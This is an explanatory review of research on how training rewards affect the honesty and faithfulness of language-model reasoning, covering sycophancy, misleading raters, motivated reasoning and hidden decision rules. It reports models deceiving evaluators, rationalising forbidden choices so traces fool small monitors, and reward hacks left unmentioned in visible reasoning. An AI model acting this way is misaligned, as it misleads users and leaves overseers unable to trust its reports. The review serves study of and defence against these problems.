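A slight preference among raters for agreement can make a model much more likely to agree with users. If raters choose the response that agrees with the user in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, that response scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under the reward formula in the second section, with *b* = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 58. A model that agreed with users' mistakes 20% of the time before training would then do so about 94% of the time.

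Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that all five assistants they tested were sycophantic, meaning they tended to tell users what they want to hear. In a large set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people chose. Both people and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during training on those models' scores, but the model being trained was already sycophantic at the start.

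In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its solutions to programming problems. Training on preference rewards made the model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, but it had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write programs whose faults were harder to spot.

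Those experiments concerned the arguments a model shows its users. Later work has looked at the reasoning trace, which developers increasingly use to monitor models.

### Justifying a rewarded choice

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a model to prefer certain answers, then told it to follow principles that called for the opposite. They wanted to know what the model would write in its trace when its training and its instructions conflicted. All five experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

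| Questions | What training rewarded | What the later instructions favored |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Complying | Avoiding harm |
| A sure outcome or a gamble | The sure outcome | The gamble |
| A sure outcome or a gamble | The gamble | The sure outcome |
| A smaller benefit now or a larger one later | The benefit now | The benefit later |
| A smaller benefit now or a larger one later | The benefit later | The benefit now |

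For the harmful requests, a second copy of the model played the part of a user and scored each response from 1 (a refusal) to 10 (full compliance). For the other questions, a program gave 1 point for recommending the favored option and 0 otherwise. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to each question, and training pushed it toward the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest. Howe and Carroll penalized badly formatted responses but did not directly reward or penalize the content of the traces.

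They then tested the models on new questions, with a list of principles added to the prompt. As training progressed, all five models followed the principles less often, and their traces more often contained arguments that the forbidden choice was consistent with the principles. One model wrote that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so draw attention to racism. Another was told to favor long-term benefit but recommended the immediate reward, and one of its reasons was "I may not even need it in a year".

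Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, psychology's term for reasoning toward a conclusion the reasoner already wants. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning. A model might reach its answer through a distorted argument and report that argument exactly. The trace would then be faithful, though the argument would still be bad. In the terms used here, the clearest failure is in validity, since the principles don't support the conclusion. The experiments don't establish whether the traces were also unfaithful.

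The prompt may have encouraged this behavior. In the main experiments, Howe and Carroll asked the model what it thought the right response was before asking it to work through the principles, which invites a justification after the fact. When they instead told the models just to follow the principles, the models complied more often on average, but in most settings compliance still fell during training.

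### How well other models noticed

To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each trace from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them rated 50 traces by hand, matching the model's rating exactly in 27 cases and coming within one point in 46. Llama 3 8B was a much poorer judge, and the researchers disagreed with a large proportion of its verdicts.

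Howe and Carroll also gave the small model an easier job, monitoring whether a response followed the principles. In one condition it saw the principles and the final answer, and in the other it also saw the trace. They counted the cases in which the monitor caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the trace. This number rose during training on every task. When Gemini was the monitor, this happened in at most two of about 60 cases, with no upward trend.

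The count shows that a persuasive trace can turn a monitor's correct verdict into a wrong one. It includes only cases where the trace made the verdict worse, so it doesn't measure how often the trace helped. Howe and Carroll point out that companies often use small models as monitors to save time and money. Passing difficult cases to a larger model might not solve the problem, because a small monitor misled by the trace may not identify the case as difficult.

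The researchers used one family of models to produce the traces, ran each experiment once, and trained on fewer than 240 examples per task. All of those examples rewarded the unwanted behavior, whereas only a few percent might do so in a real training set, and the researchers don't know whether the effect would shrink in proportion.

### Did the reward create this reasoning?

The paired experiments are the best evidence here for the reward-based view. Copies of the same model, with the same pretraining and practice questions, learned to distort their principles to favor either caution or risk, depending on which answer was rewarded. The strong version of the data view can't explain this, because the copies differed only in the reward and in the responses they wrote while training on it.

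The reward determined which conclusion the model defended, but it probably did not teach the model how to defend it. The list of principles appeared only at test time, so training could not have rewarded the model for explaining such principles away. More likely, training gave the model a strong preference for one answer, and the prompt then required it to discuss principles that supported a different one. The model explained them away with a kind of argument it could already write, which it may have learned from human text or from its earlier training as an assistant.

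Training on examples can also produce motivated reasoning, without any reward. Howe and Carroll cite work by James Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on harmful responses and found that the models began to play down the danger of their actions in their reasoning traces.

Sharma and colleagues' finding that sycophancy was present before the preference training also supports the view that rewards amplify existing tendencies rather than create new ones. The limit described in the second section, that training can reward only what a model tries, supports it too. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this limit to motivations as well as behavior. If the model reaches a rewarded answer sometimes by flattering the user and sometimes by checking the facts, both can become more common.

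Reinforcement learning could still create new arguments, since it can combine familiar steps into new procedures, as the string-rewriting experiments in the second section showed. To find out whether this happens with motivated reasoning, researchers would have to measure how often the starting model already argues this way under the same instructions, then vary that rate while keeping the reward fixed.

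### Why false steps survive an outcome reward

Flattery can't raise an outcome reward that comes from an answer key, but that reward is a single score for the whole response. Suppose a model writes four responses to a question, and the first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, subtracts the average reward of 0.5 from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5, which gives scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in the first response gets the same +1. If its trace contains a false sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely along with the rest.

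A false step becomes rarer only if responses that contain it tend to fail. The reward formula from the second section makes this precise. Write *k* for 1/*b*, so that *p*(*y*|*x*) is proportional to *p*₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*k* *r*(*x*,*y*)), and imagine increasing *k* slowly from zero. The logarithm of each response's probability then changes at the rate of its own reward minus the average reward. Let *s* be the share of responses to a question that have some trait, such as a false step. Adding up the changes over those responses gives

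d*s*/d*k* = *s*(1 − *s*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀),

where *R*₁ is the average reward of responses with the trait and *R*₀ is the average reward of responses without it.

Suppose 20% of traces contain a certain false statement. If those traces reach the right answer 60% of the time and the others 90% of the time, the initial rate of change is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.048, and the statement becomes rarer. If both kinds of trace succeed equally often, the rate is zero. If traces with the false statement succeed more often, it becomes more common.

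This fits the chess experiments in the previous section, where an outcome reward made the moves named in the traces more accurate even though it didn't score those moves.

### The right move for the wrong reason

Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a program can work out the best move in every position. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used the game to train three small models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The reward depended on the format of the response, whether the move was legal and whether it was the best one. The strongest model chose the best move in 8.0% of positions before training and 75.6% afterward.

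Its traces could still misdescribe the board. In one position, X was to move with this layout:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| empty | O | X |
| X | empty | X |
| O | empty | O |

The model correctly chose the center, which wins by completing the middle row. But in its trace, it claimed to win along the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, which is impossible because O holds the bottom-right corner. In another position, which had one O and six empty squares, the model wrote in its trace that there were two O's and one empty square, but it still made a best move.

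In a third example, the model wrote a plan for O to force a win, and its move counted as optimal. But X already threatened to win in two places, so O would lose whatever it did. The plan was false, and the "optimal" label is weak evidence of the model's skill.

Nagar and Tan give these as examples and don't report how often such errors occur. They also tested whether the model's activations contained information about the board. Simple probes could identify with perfect accuracy whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, both before and after training. The probes did much worse at identifying the strategic situation, such as whether a player had to block, and did not improve after training.

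They then took pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and copied activations from one board's run into the other's at the point where the model answers. When they did this near the end of the network, the model chose the best move for the board the activations came from in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. The model's internal state at that point therefore contains information about the board, and this information determines the move. The experiment doesn't show whether the information came from the prompt or the trace, so the faulty descriptions could be irrelevant to the move or only partly wrong in ways that did no harm.

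Data can change how often an outcome reward leads to such reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used another model to judge whether a trace logically supported its answer. The paper calls this faithfulness, though it is closer to validity as defined here. Trained on eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward within 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. Llama's correct answers more often came with reasoning that didn't support them. Its score on a separate set of problems rose by 10.8 points, compared with 29.7 for Qwen. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorized many of the answers.

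They then fine-tuned one copy of the base Llama model on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning traces and another on the same problems with final solutions only. After the same reinforcement learning, the copy trained on traces more often wrote reasoning that supported its answers, and it improved more on new problems. Additional pretraining on mathematical text strengthened the effect. The reward was the same for both copies, so the earlier data influenced whether the model earned it through sound reasoning.

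Another of their experiments suggests that reasoning doesn't simply follow the reward. Patterns from earlier training can apparently withstand a bad reward, at least for a while and in familiar subjects. They replaced the correct answer to 70% of the practice problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, so training rewarded that error. The Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science, but Llama's performance suffered once half of the answers were wrong.

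### Learning a rule without stating it

Outcome rewards can also teach a model to use a fact that it never gives as a reason. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers asked Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a loan officer, explain its reasoning and then approve or reject each applicant. Without telling the model the rule, they rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

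After training, about 99.5% of the model's decisions on new applicants followed nationality, but nationality never appeared as a factor in its traces. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of the traces, about the same as before training (42.8%), usually in an opening summary of the application.

Instead, the model judged the same finances differently. One pair of applications described a 65-year-old man with an income of $63,265 and expenses of $64,355. For the Canadian, the model treated the shortfall as a minor concern and the $5,000 loan as small relative to income. For the American, it treated the shortfall as a sign of financial strain and the loan as a significant part of income. Either trace could pass for an ordinary assessment, so a reader would have to compare them to notice the problem.

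The researchers tested whether these assessments affected the decision. They took 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept each trace fixed and let the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. The traces largely determined the answers, so they were faithful in the first of the two senses distinguished earlier. They were unfaithful in the second sense because they didn't mention the applicant's nationality, which had shaped them.

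This is stronger evidence of a misleading trace than most of the hint experiments provide, because here one fact decided almost every case. A hint may slightly influence many small choices without deciding any of them.

Similar experiments with other attributes, such as gender, age and occupation, produced mostly small changes in how often the model cited the attribute. Citations tended to increase if they had accompanied correct decisions before training, and to decrease if they had accompanied wrong ones. The equation for d*s*/d*k* predicts this, because the sign of *R*₁ − *R*₀ determines whether a trait spreads. It also suggests why the changes were small. Once nearly every decision is correct, traces that cite the attribute and traces that don't earn the same reward, so training no longer favors either kind. And if a model never cites nationality to begin with, *s* is zero and training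 can't amplify it.

The researchers call their results preliminary. They used a single chat model. The reward taught it what to decide, but it may have left nationality out of its reasons for refusing a loan because its earlier training discouraged mentioning it. The researchers also found it hard to define when a trace counts as citing an attribute, especially one that bankers may legitimately consider.

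### Factual errors after different kinds of post-training

Most outcome rewards come from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how post-training for such tasks affects a model's factual knowledge. They tested reasoning models on two sets of factual questions and compared them with the models they were trained from, or close relatives of those models. The table shows two examples of each training recipe, with the percentage of correct answers before and after.

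| Post-training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on traces, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 to 28.5 | 76.8 to 79.0 |
| Fine-tuning on traces, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 to 9.0 | 68.1 to 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 to 1.8 | 45.4 to 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 to 5.9 | 64.1 to 58.5 |
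| Fine-tuning on traces only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 7.2 to 3.9 | 63.2 to 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning on traces only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 to 5.2 | 60.6 to 62.3 |

All four models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved on both sets. All five with fine-tuning alone did worse on average, and the three with reinforcement learning alone mostly did worse. Yao and colleagues found that models with only one stage were more likely to repeat the same flawed line of thought in different words. Those with reinforcement learning alone also tended to give answers that didn't match their reasoning traces.

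These are released models, so the training recipes may not have caused the differences. The models with both stages came from large developers who could use more and better data. Yao and colleagues also used different kinds of baseline, comparing DeepSeek-R1 with a finished chat model but MiMo-7B-RL-Zero with a base model that had three example answers in its prompt. Still, the results make it hard to blame outcome rewards themselves for factual errors, since the most accurate group had received them too.

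Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination. A model that replies "I don't know" gets no credit, just like one that invents an answer. If training made a model more cautious, its score on this test could fall.

### The incentive to guess

The same scoring problem affects training. Kalai and colleagues, whose proof about errors from error-free text is described above, argue that models keep guessing after pretraining because most tests and rewards count "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

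Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Guessing earns more on average at any confidence above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so "I don't know" is the better answer.

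The scoring can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first guesses at the remaining 40 and gets 30% of them right, while the second says "I don't know". Under ordinary grading, the first scores 72 and the second 60, although the first gave 28 wrong answers and the second gave none. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first scores 72 − 28 = 44 and the second still scores 60.

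A developer can choose the penalty to match the confidence they want a model to have before it answers. Let *q* be the probability that the answer is right and *c* the cost of a wrong answer. The average score for answering is

*q* − *c*(1 − *q*).

This is above zero when *q*/(1 − *q*) > *c*. To make answering worthwhile only when *q* is above a threshold *t*, the score has to be exactly zero at *q* = *t*, which gives

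*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 30% | Average score for an answer at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the question, so that a model can learn to answer more freely when mistakes do little harm. The threshold should be higher for someone checking a drug dose, who doesn't want a guess, than for someone brainstorming shop names, who may want every idea.

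With this penalty, the average reward for answering depends on how often the model is right, whatever confidence it expresses. If a model says it is 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time, answering at *c* = 3 earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, and training will push it to abstain. To abstain when it should on new questions, though, the model needs some internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Yao and colleagues found that this signal was weaker in reasoning models that had gone through only one of the two stages of post-training than in those that had gone through both.

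Pretraining data can supply the words "I don't know" and influence how well a model recognizes unfamiliar questions, but the scoring rule determines whether using those words scores better than guessing. Penalizing wrong answers still leaves the reasoning trace unchecked, so a model can get full credit for a correct answer it reached through false statements.

### Measuring the pressure behind a trait

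Training runs often combine several rewards, so it can be hard to tell which one encouraged a habit. In the simple case above, the total pressure on a trait is the sum of the pressures from each reward. Suppose 20% of traces are rationalizations. They lead to the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 75% for other traces, but raters score them 0.3 points higher. The correctness reward contributes 0.16 × (−0.05) = −0.008 to the rate of change, and the preference reward contributes 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.048. Rationalization therefore becomes more common because of the preference reward.

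A real network complicates this calculation because its responses to different questions depend on the same parameters. For example, Howe and Carroll observed that traces explaining away the principles became more common, even though training never rewarded a trace for doing so and the equation therefore gives no direct pressure toward it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several models and training setups. They want to replace qualitative arguments about why traits spread with measurements that others can check, and to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common so that developers can address them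 directly. For motivated reasoning, such measurements could help researchers tell whether a reward is amplifying a habit the model already had or whether the habit is spreading from training on something else.

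## Training that aims at truthful reasoning directly

Developers can also train directly for truthful reasoning, by choosing different training text or by rewarding something other than a correct or popular answer. If the strong version of the data view is right, a new reward should add little once the text has been improved.

### Curating and annotating text

In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed three ways to change the text that models learn to imitate:

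- Selection: give more weight to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions among scientists, and write new texts that are accurate and explain their claims.
- Annotation: include judgments about which statements are true, such as the flags that social media users put on false posts.
- Grounding: add material that helps settle whether a statement is true, such as maps, sensor readings and databases.

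Selection removes false statements from the training data, while annotation keeps and labels them. Later evidence gives some reason to prefer annotation, since the small models that Ravfogel and colleagues studied needed some false statements in their training text to learn to tell true statements from false ones. But whoever writes the labels has to know which statements are true. Evans and colleagues also expect AI systems to eventually write most web text, which may make accurate text harder to identify.

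Neither method addresses sentences that become false when a model copies them, a problem described in the second section. For example, when asked for the closest supermarket, GPT-3 placed it on the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, although the researchers were in Oxford.

Evans and colleagues also considered training that penalizes false statements, with people checking the model's statements against clear criteria, such as scientific accuracy. They point out that curated text and human feedback both depend on people knowing what is true, so neither can easily make a model truthful about matters that people can't evaluate. One suggestion is to train each new model on the judgments of a person assisted by many copies of the previous model.

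### Treating claims as evidence

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a way to learn from false text without first finding out which text is false. The core of their design is a Predictor, a network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The design has three parts:

1. Rewriting the text: a program turns most sources into records of who said what. A false claim on a website becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true, because the society did state this. The plain factual form, with no speaker, is only for direct measurements, proven statements and the output of programs that have actually run.
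2. Inferring the hidden truth: whenever a record has the form "A asserts x", training must treat the truth of x as a hidden variable that may help explain why A said it. A second network, the Explainer, suggests other hidden facts that may be relevant.
3. Asking in the factual form: a user who wants to know about the world asks how probable x is, and not what A or anyone else would say about x.

The simplest case shows how an assertion becomes evidence. Let *c* be the record "A asserts x". Then

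*P*(*c*) = *P*(x) *P*(*c* | x) + *P*(not x) *P*(*c* | not x).

To predict *c* this way, a model needs an estimate of how likely x is, and of how often A would assert x if it were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of x after the model has read the record:

*P*(x | *c*) = *P*(x) *P*(*c* | x) / *P*(*c*).

Suppose four travel blogs say that New York is farther north than Rome, and one geographical survey says the opposite. Each blog would make this claim 60% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false, because the misconception is common. The survey gets such comparisons wrong 1% of the time. If the claim starts at even odds and the sources are independent, the odds in its favor become (0.6/0.5)⁴ × (0.01/0.99), or about 0.021, a probability of about 2%. A model that only reproduced the proportions in its training text would answer New York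 80% of the time.

In this invented example, the reliability of each source is given. The Predictor would have to infer it from the same records, for instance by learning which sources tend to agree with measurements.

### A new objective as well as new data

Rewriting the text would achieve little on its own. Ordinary pretraining on these records would teach a model to predict what people assert, but would give it no direct practice at judging whether x is true, because few records include that information. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a loss that reaches zero only when the Predictor's answer to every question equals the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the records and the starting assumptions. They also forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of an answer, such as a reward for users' approval.

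If the method worked, it would be evidence for a combination of data and objective, not for the strong version of the data view. Researchers could separate the effects of data and objective by training four models, one for each pairing of the original or rewritten text with the ordinary or new objective.

The objective also covers reasoning. The Predictor can answer immediately, or it can take a set of hidden statements from the Explainer, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. Those statements then serve as the explanation. According to Bengio and colleagues, an argument that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent with one another and so raise the loss. This targets validity, and it should also help with faithfulness because the stated probabilities feed into the answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the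 network might still hold beliefs that it can't put into words and that could affect its answers.

"Honest" here means that the Predictor's answers are calibrated and don't serve any goal. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the records are misleading or too few.

### Would the factual form generalize?

Outside mathematics and formal science, almost every record would be an assertion. In politics or history, for example, the Predictor would rarely see the factual form with a known answer, so it might not learn to use that form properly.

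Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor is trained indirectly in every domain, because it has to estimate whether x is true whenever somebody asserts x. They also expect a hidden fact to be the simplest explanation of many records. If a chemical compound has some property, that one fact explains what many authors wrote about it in different languages and years.

The weak point in this reply is that the hidden variable for "x is true" could come to mean "people generally accept x", which would also explain why many people assert x. Bengio and colleagues accept that skill with language doesn't guarantee the intended meaning, but they argue that a wrong meaning would fit badly with the rest of the evidence, including paraphrases, contradictions and measurements. In Krestnikov's experiments, however, models favored correct solutions over scattered errors but generally not over errors that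 followed one consistent rule. Agreement among texts may therefore not expose a consistent misconception, and exposing it would depend mostly on the measurements.

Bengio and colleagues describe their claims about generalization as premises that need empirical testing, and they report no experiments. They suggest asking about the same claim in both forms and checking whether answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation. They also set requirements for the rewriting program but don't supply a finished one.

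Their formal result about overconfidence is that, with enough training, the Predictor will almost never be very sure of something that the posterior leaves uncertain, such as giving 96% where the posterior is below 90%. This proof also depends on a strong assumption, that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all questions. The result follows from that assumption in a few lines, but it is harder to establish whether a real network would converge.

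### Rewarding each step

Process supervision grades the individual steps of a reasoning trace, so a bad step can lower the reward even when the answer is right. This method changes the reward and can leave the initial data unchanged.

The equation for d*s*/d*k* in the previous section shows the difference. Suppose 20% of traces contain one invalid step out of five, and these traces reach the right answer 75% of the time. The other traces have only valid steps, but they also succeed only 75% of the time because some start from a false fact. The table compares three rewards.

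| What earns the reward | Average with the invalid step | Average without it | Initial rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Half for the answer, half for the share of valid steps | 0.775 | 0.875 | −0.016 |
| The answer, but only if every step is valid | 0 | 0.75 | −0.12 |

The strictest reward removes the invalid step fastest. But a model that never writes a fully valid solution to a hard problem gets no reward on that problem, so it has no successful attempt to learn from.

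Zhang and colleagues compared rewards like these (discussed in the second section) and found that rewarding the steps reduced reasoning errors. This is direct evidence against the strong version of the data view, at least for validity in small models.

The method works only as well as its grader, and both people and trained models can prefer a step that only looks right. The review *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* describes a simpler failure in MiniMax-M1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its developers trained its reasoning traces with a reward model that favored length. The model learned to earn reward by writing longer traces, and the developers had to recalibrate the reward model repeatedly.

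Even a perfect grader of reasoning steps would not guarantee faithfulness. In case (d) from the first section, a user's hint decides the answer, but every step about the latitudes of Rome and New York is accurate and valid, so the grader would give the trace the highest score.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can reach a wrong answer and still be honest about how unsure it is. Developers can encourage this by asking for a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 with each answer and scoring the two together. By contrast, the penalty for wrong answers in the previous section only affects whether the model answers at all.

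A poorly chosen scoring rule can reward a model for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose a model that states confidence *c* earns *c* points for a right answer and 1 − *c* for a wrong one. If its chance of being right is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, but stating 100% earns 0.6.

The Brier score avoids the problem by penalizing the squared error of the stated confidence. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One possible reward is

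*y* − (*c* − *y*)².

If the answer is right with probability *q*, the average reward is

*q* − [*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*²] = *q*² − (*c* − *q*)².

The last term is zero only at *c* = *q*, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.20 |
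| 80% | 80% | 0.64 |

The separate point for a right answer is necessary because, with the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. With both terms, the best average reward is *q*², which increases with *q*, the chance of being right.

Models can often state useful confidence without this training. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two families of models on 100 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time for one model and 94% for the other. These figures are imprecise because the models gave only nine and eight wrong answers. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning moved 4% to 9% of answers across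 a confidence threshold of 0.8.

Meyer and colleagues also tried to judge confidence from agreement, by generating three more answers to each question. This worked less well, partly because agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently. All three new answers matched the original wrong answer in four of the nine errors and two of the eight.

A confidence reward applies to the final answer, so a model could accurately state its chance of being right even after a reasoning trace full of false statements.

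### Rewarding confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers introduced a method that trains a model to answer and then write a separate confession about whether it misbehaved. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, and the trained models rarely failed to report misbehavior.

Rewarding confessions separately from task performance can give a model a reason to admit cheating. Suppose a model has earned 1 point by cheating on a programming test. If it loses the point by admitting this, it ends with 0 points for admitting and 1 for denying. If it keeps the point and earns another for an accurate confession, it ends with 2 for admitting and 1 for denying. Separate rewards don't discourage the cheating itself, and they encourage honesty only when the grader can tell whether the confession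 is accurate.

Developers can get a similar effect from examples alone. *Split Personality Training* describes a 2025 method called Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trains a model to admit factual mistakes in its answers to simple questions. Models trained this way also became more willing to admit to hidden goals, which the examples did not cover. This fits the idea that training, through either data or reward, can select a general habit of candor that the model already has.

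*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of added parameters, which are switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reporter therefore can't make the model worse at its task, but it also can't make the original trace more truthful.

Some such training seems necessary. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers described a situation to a model and asked how it would behave. The answers had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what the model did, and models tended to understate harmful behavior. Asking which of two situations would be more likely to produce the behavior raised the correlation to 0.22, but asking about AI assistants in general gave 0.16, so much of what a model says about itself may be general knowledge about assistants. Confessing is easier because it concerns an answer the model has just written, but a model can only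 confess to influences it can detect.

### Rewarding informative traces

Judging whether a trace is true requires a grader. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for one by rewarding the model for how much its trace reveals about the output that follows, which they can calculate from the model's own probabilities. They aim to make traces more useful for monitoring.

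They measure this with mutual information. If *X* is the prompt, *Z* the trace and *O* the output, the mutual information between trace and output, given the prompt, is

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = average of log₂[*p*(*O* | *X*, *Z*) / *p*(*O* | *X*)].

The mutual information between the trace and the output, given the prompt, measures how much a reader's uncertainty about the output falls, on average, when they see the trace as well as the prompt. Suppose a model answers "Rome" half the time and "New York" the other half. If the trace always shows which answer will follow, the mutual information is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. If the answer suggested by the trace follows 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits. If the trace has no bearing on the answer, it is zero.

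To turn this into a reward, Anwar and colleagues sample several traces and outputs for each prompt. The reward for trace *i* is

(1/length of *o*ᵢ) × [log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log(average over *k* of *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

which is high when an output is much more probable after its own trace than after the others. They concentrate the training on the less informative traces by capping the reward for the rest. They also penalize changes in which outputs follow a given trace, so that the words of a trace keep roughly the meaning they had before.

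An informative trace may still be false. The trace in case (b) from the first section predicts the answer perfectly, even though it gives the wrong latitude for Rome. The reward doesn't depend on whether the trace's statements are true, or even on whether the model represents them as true.

The mutual-information reward can also fail to penalize a trace that omits an important factor. In the loan experiment from the previous section, the prompt included nationality, which decided almost every case. A reader who knew the model's habits could predict the decision from the prompt alone, so the mutual information would be close to zero whether or not the trace mentioned nationality, and the reward would do little to favor a trace that did.

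Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose traces had become less informative because of earlier training. In one experiment, a Qwen2.5-7B model wrote programs that often passed the visible tests without solving the problem. In another, GPT-OSS-120B played a customer support agent that denied product defects. The table shows the results. In the programming experiment, the monitor read only the traces.

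| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated on the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that were correct | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Replies that denied a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Deceptive replies that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Longer traces don't explain the programming result. When the researchers rewarded length instead, and the traces grew to about the same length, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating programs. Copying the answer into the trace doesn't explain it either, since removing the copies hardly changed the monitor's performance.

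The improvement in behavior is more surprising, because the reward did not favor correct programs or honest replies. To find out why it happened, Anwar and colleagues combined traces from one version of the programming model with the output stage of another. Most of the gain came from the new traces, from which the original model would already have written correct code. Training had shifted the model toward a better way of working that it already had, as the weak version of the data view predicts.

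Data had a large effect in the customer support experiment too. The model learned its deceptive habits from synthetic documents, and concealment also appeared in its reasoning trace, although none of the documents contained an example of concealed reasoning. The new reward then reversed much of the change without any new documents, so neither data nor reward can be the whole explanation.

The evidence about faithfulness is more tentative. Before training, the programming model often described a general solution in its trace and then wrote a program that only handled the test cases. Afterward, the trace more often described what the program did, and it had more influence on the output. On three sets of harmful requests, the trace's influence didn't increase, but traces less often contained a plan that the answer didn't follow. Another test used difficult science questions and a model whose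 traces earlier training had shortened. At least one passage clearly affected the answer in 37.4% of its traces before the new training and 41.9% after it, but the margins of error overlap widely.

Anwar and colleagues regard monitorability as a weaker property than faithfulness, since a trace can omit a cause and still help a monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that monitoring requires some mutual information between trace and output, but that this isn't sufficient, because the monitor must also extract the information and interpret it correctly.

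### When rewards reach the trace

Scoring reasoning traces on their content can make them less candid. If a grader lowers the score because a trace reveals undesirable behavior, training makes the whole response less likely, including the part that reveals the behavior. The model may then continue the behavior without revealing it in the trace.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a measurement of this effect from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In a small training run where the rewards could depend on the visible reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the visible reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26% over the same run. If those signs track the number of hacks, unmentioned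 hacks became about four times as common.

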